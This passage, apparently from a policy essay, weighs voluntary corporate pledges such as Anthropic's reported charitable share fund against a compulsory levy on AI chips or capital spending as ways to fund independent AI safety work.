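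They could do so voluntarily. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to its charitable fund, subject to its stockholders' approval. Those shares would be worth around $100 billion at the $2 trillion valuation that investors had in mind before the company went public. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, report that Anthropic has said little about which causes the fund will support. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, told them he was hopeful but would wait to see what happens.

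Voluntary gifts leave the companies in control of the money. A company is unlikely to pay much for an investigation that could embarrass it or a campaign that could stop its main product. Its fund may do much good in other areas and still neglect the safety work that most needs to be independent of the company.

A compulsory payment, such as Jones's tax on AI chips, would avoid this. As a rough guide, a 1% charge on the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026 would raise up to $7.4 billion, four times what the listed donors expect to give. An independent body, rather than the companies, could choose the recipients. The companies might pass some of the cost on to customers or build more of their data centres in countries without the charge.

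Such a law could take years to pass, and the companies would lobby against it. Until it passes, donors and governments would have to pay for most independent safety work, even if they think someone else should. They could also spend some of the money on getting the law passed.
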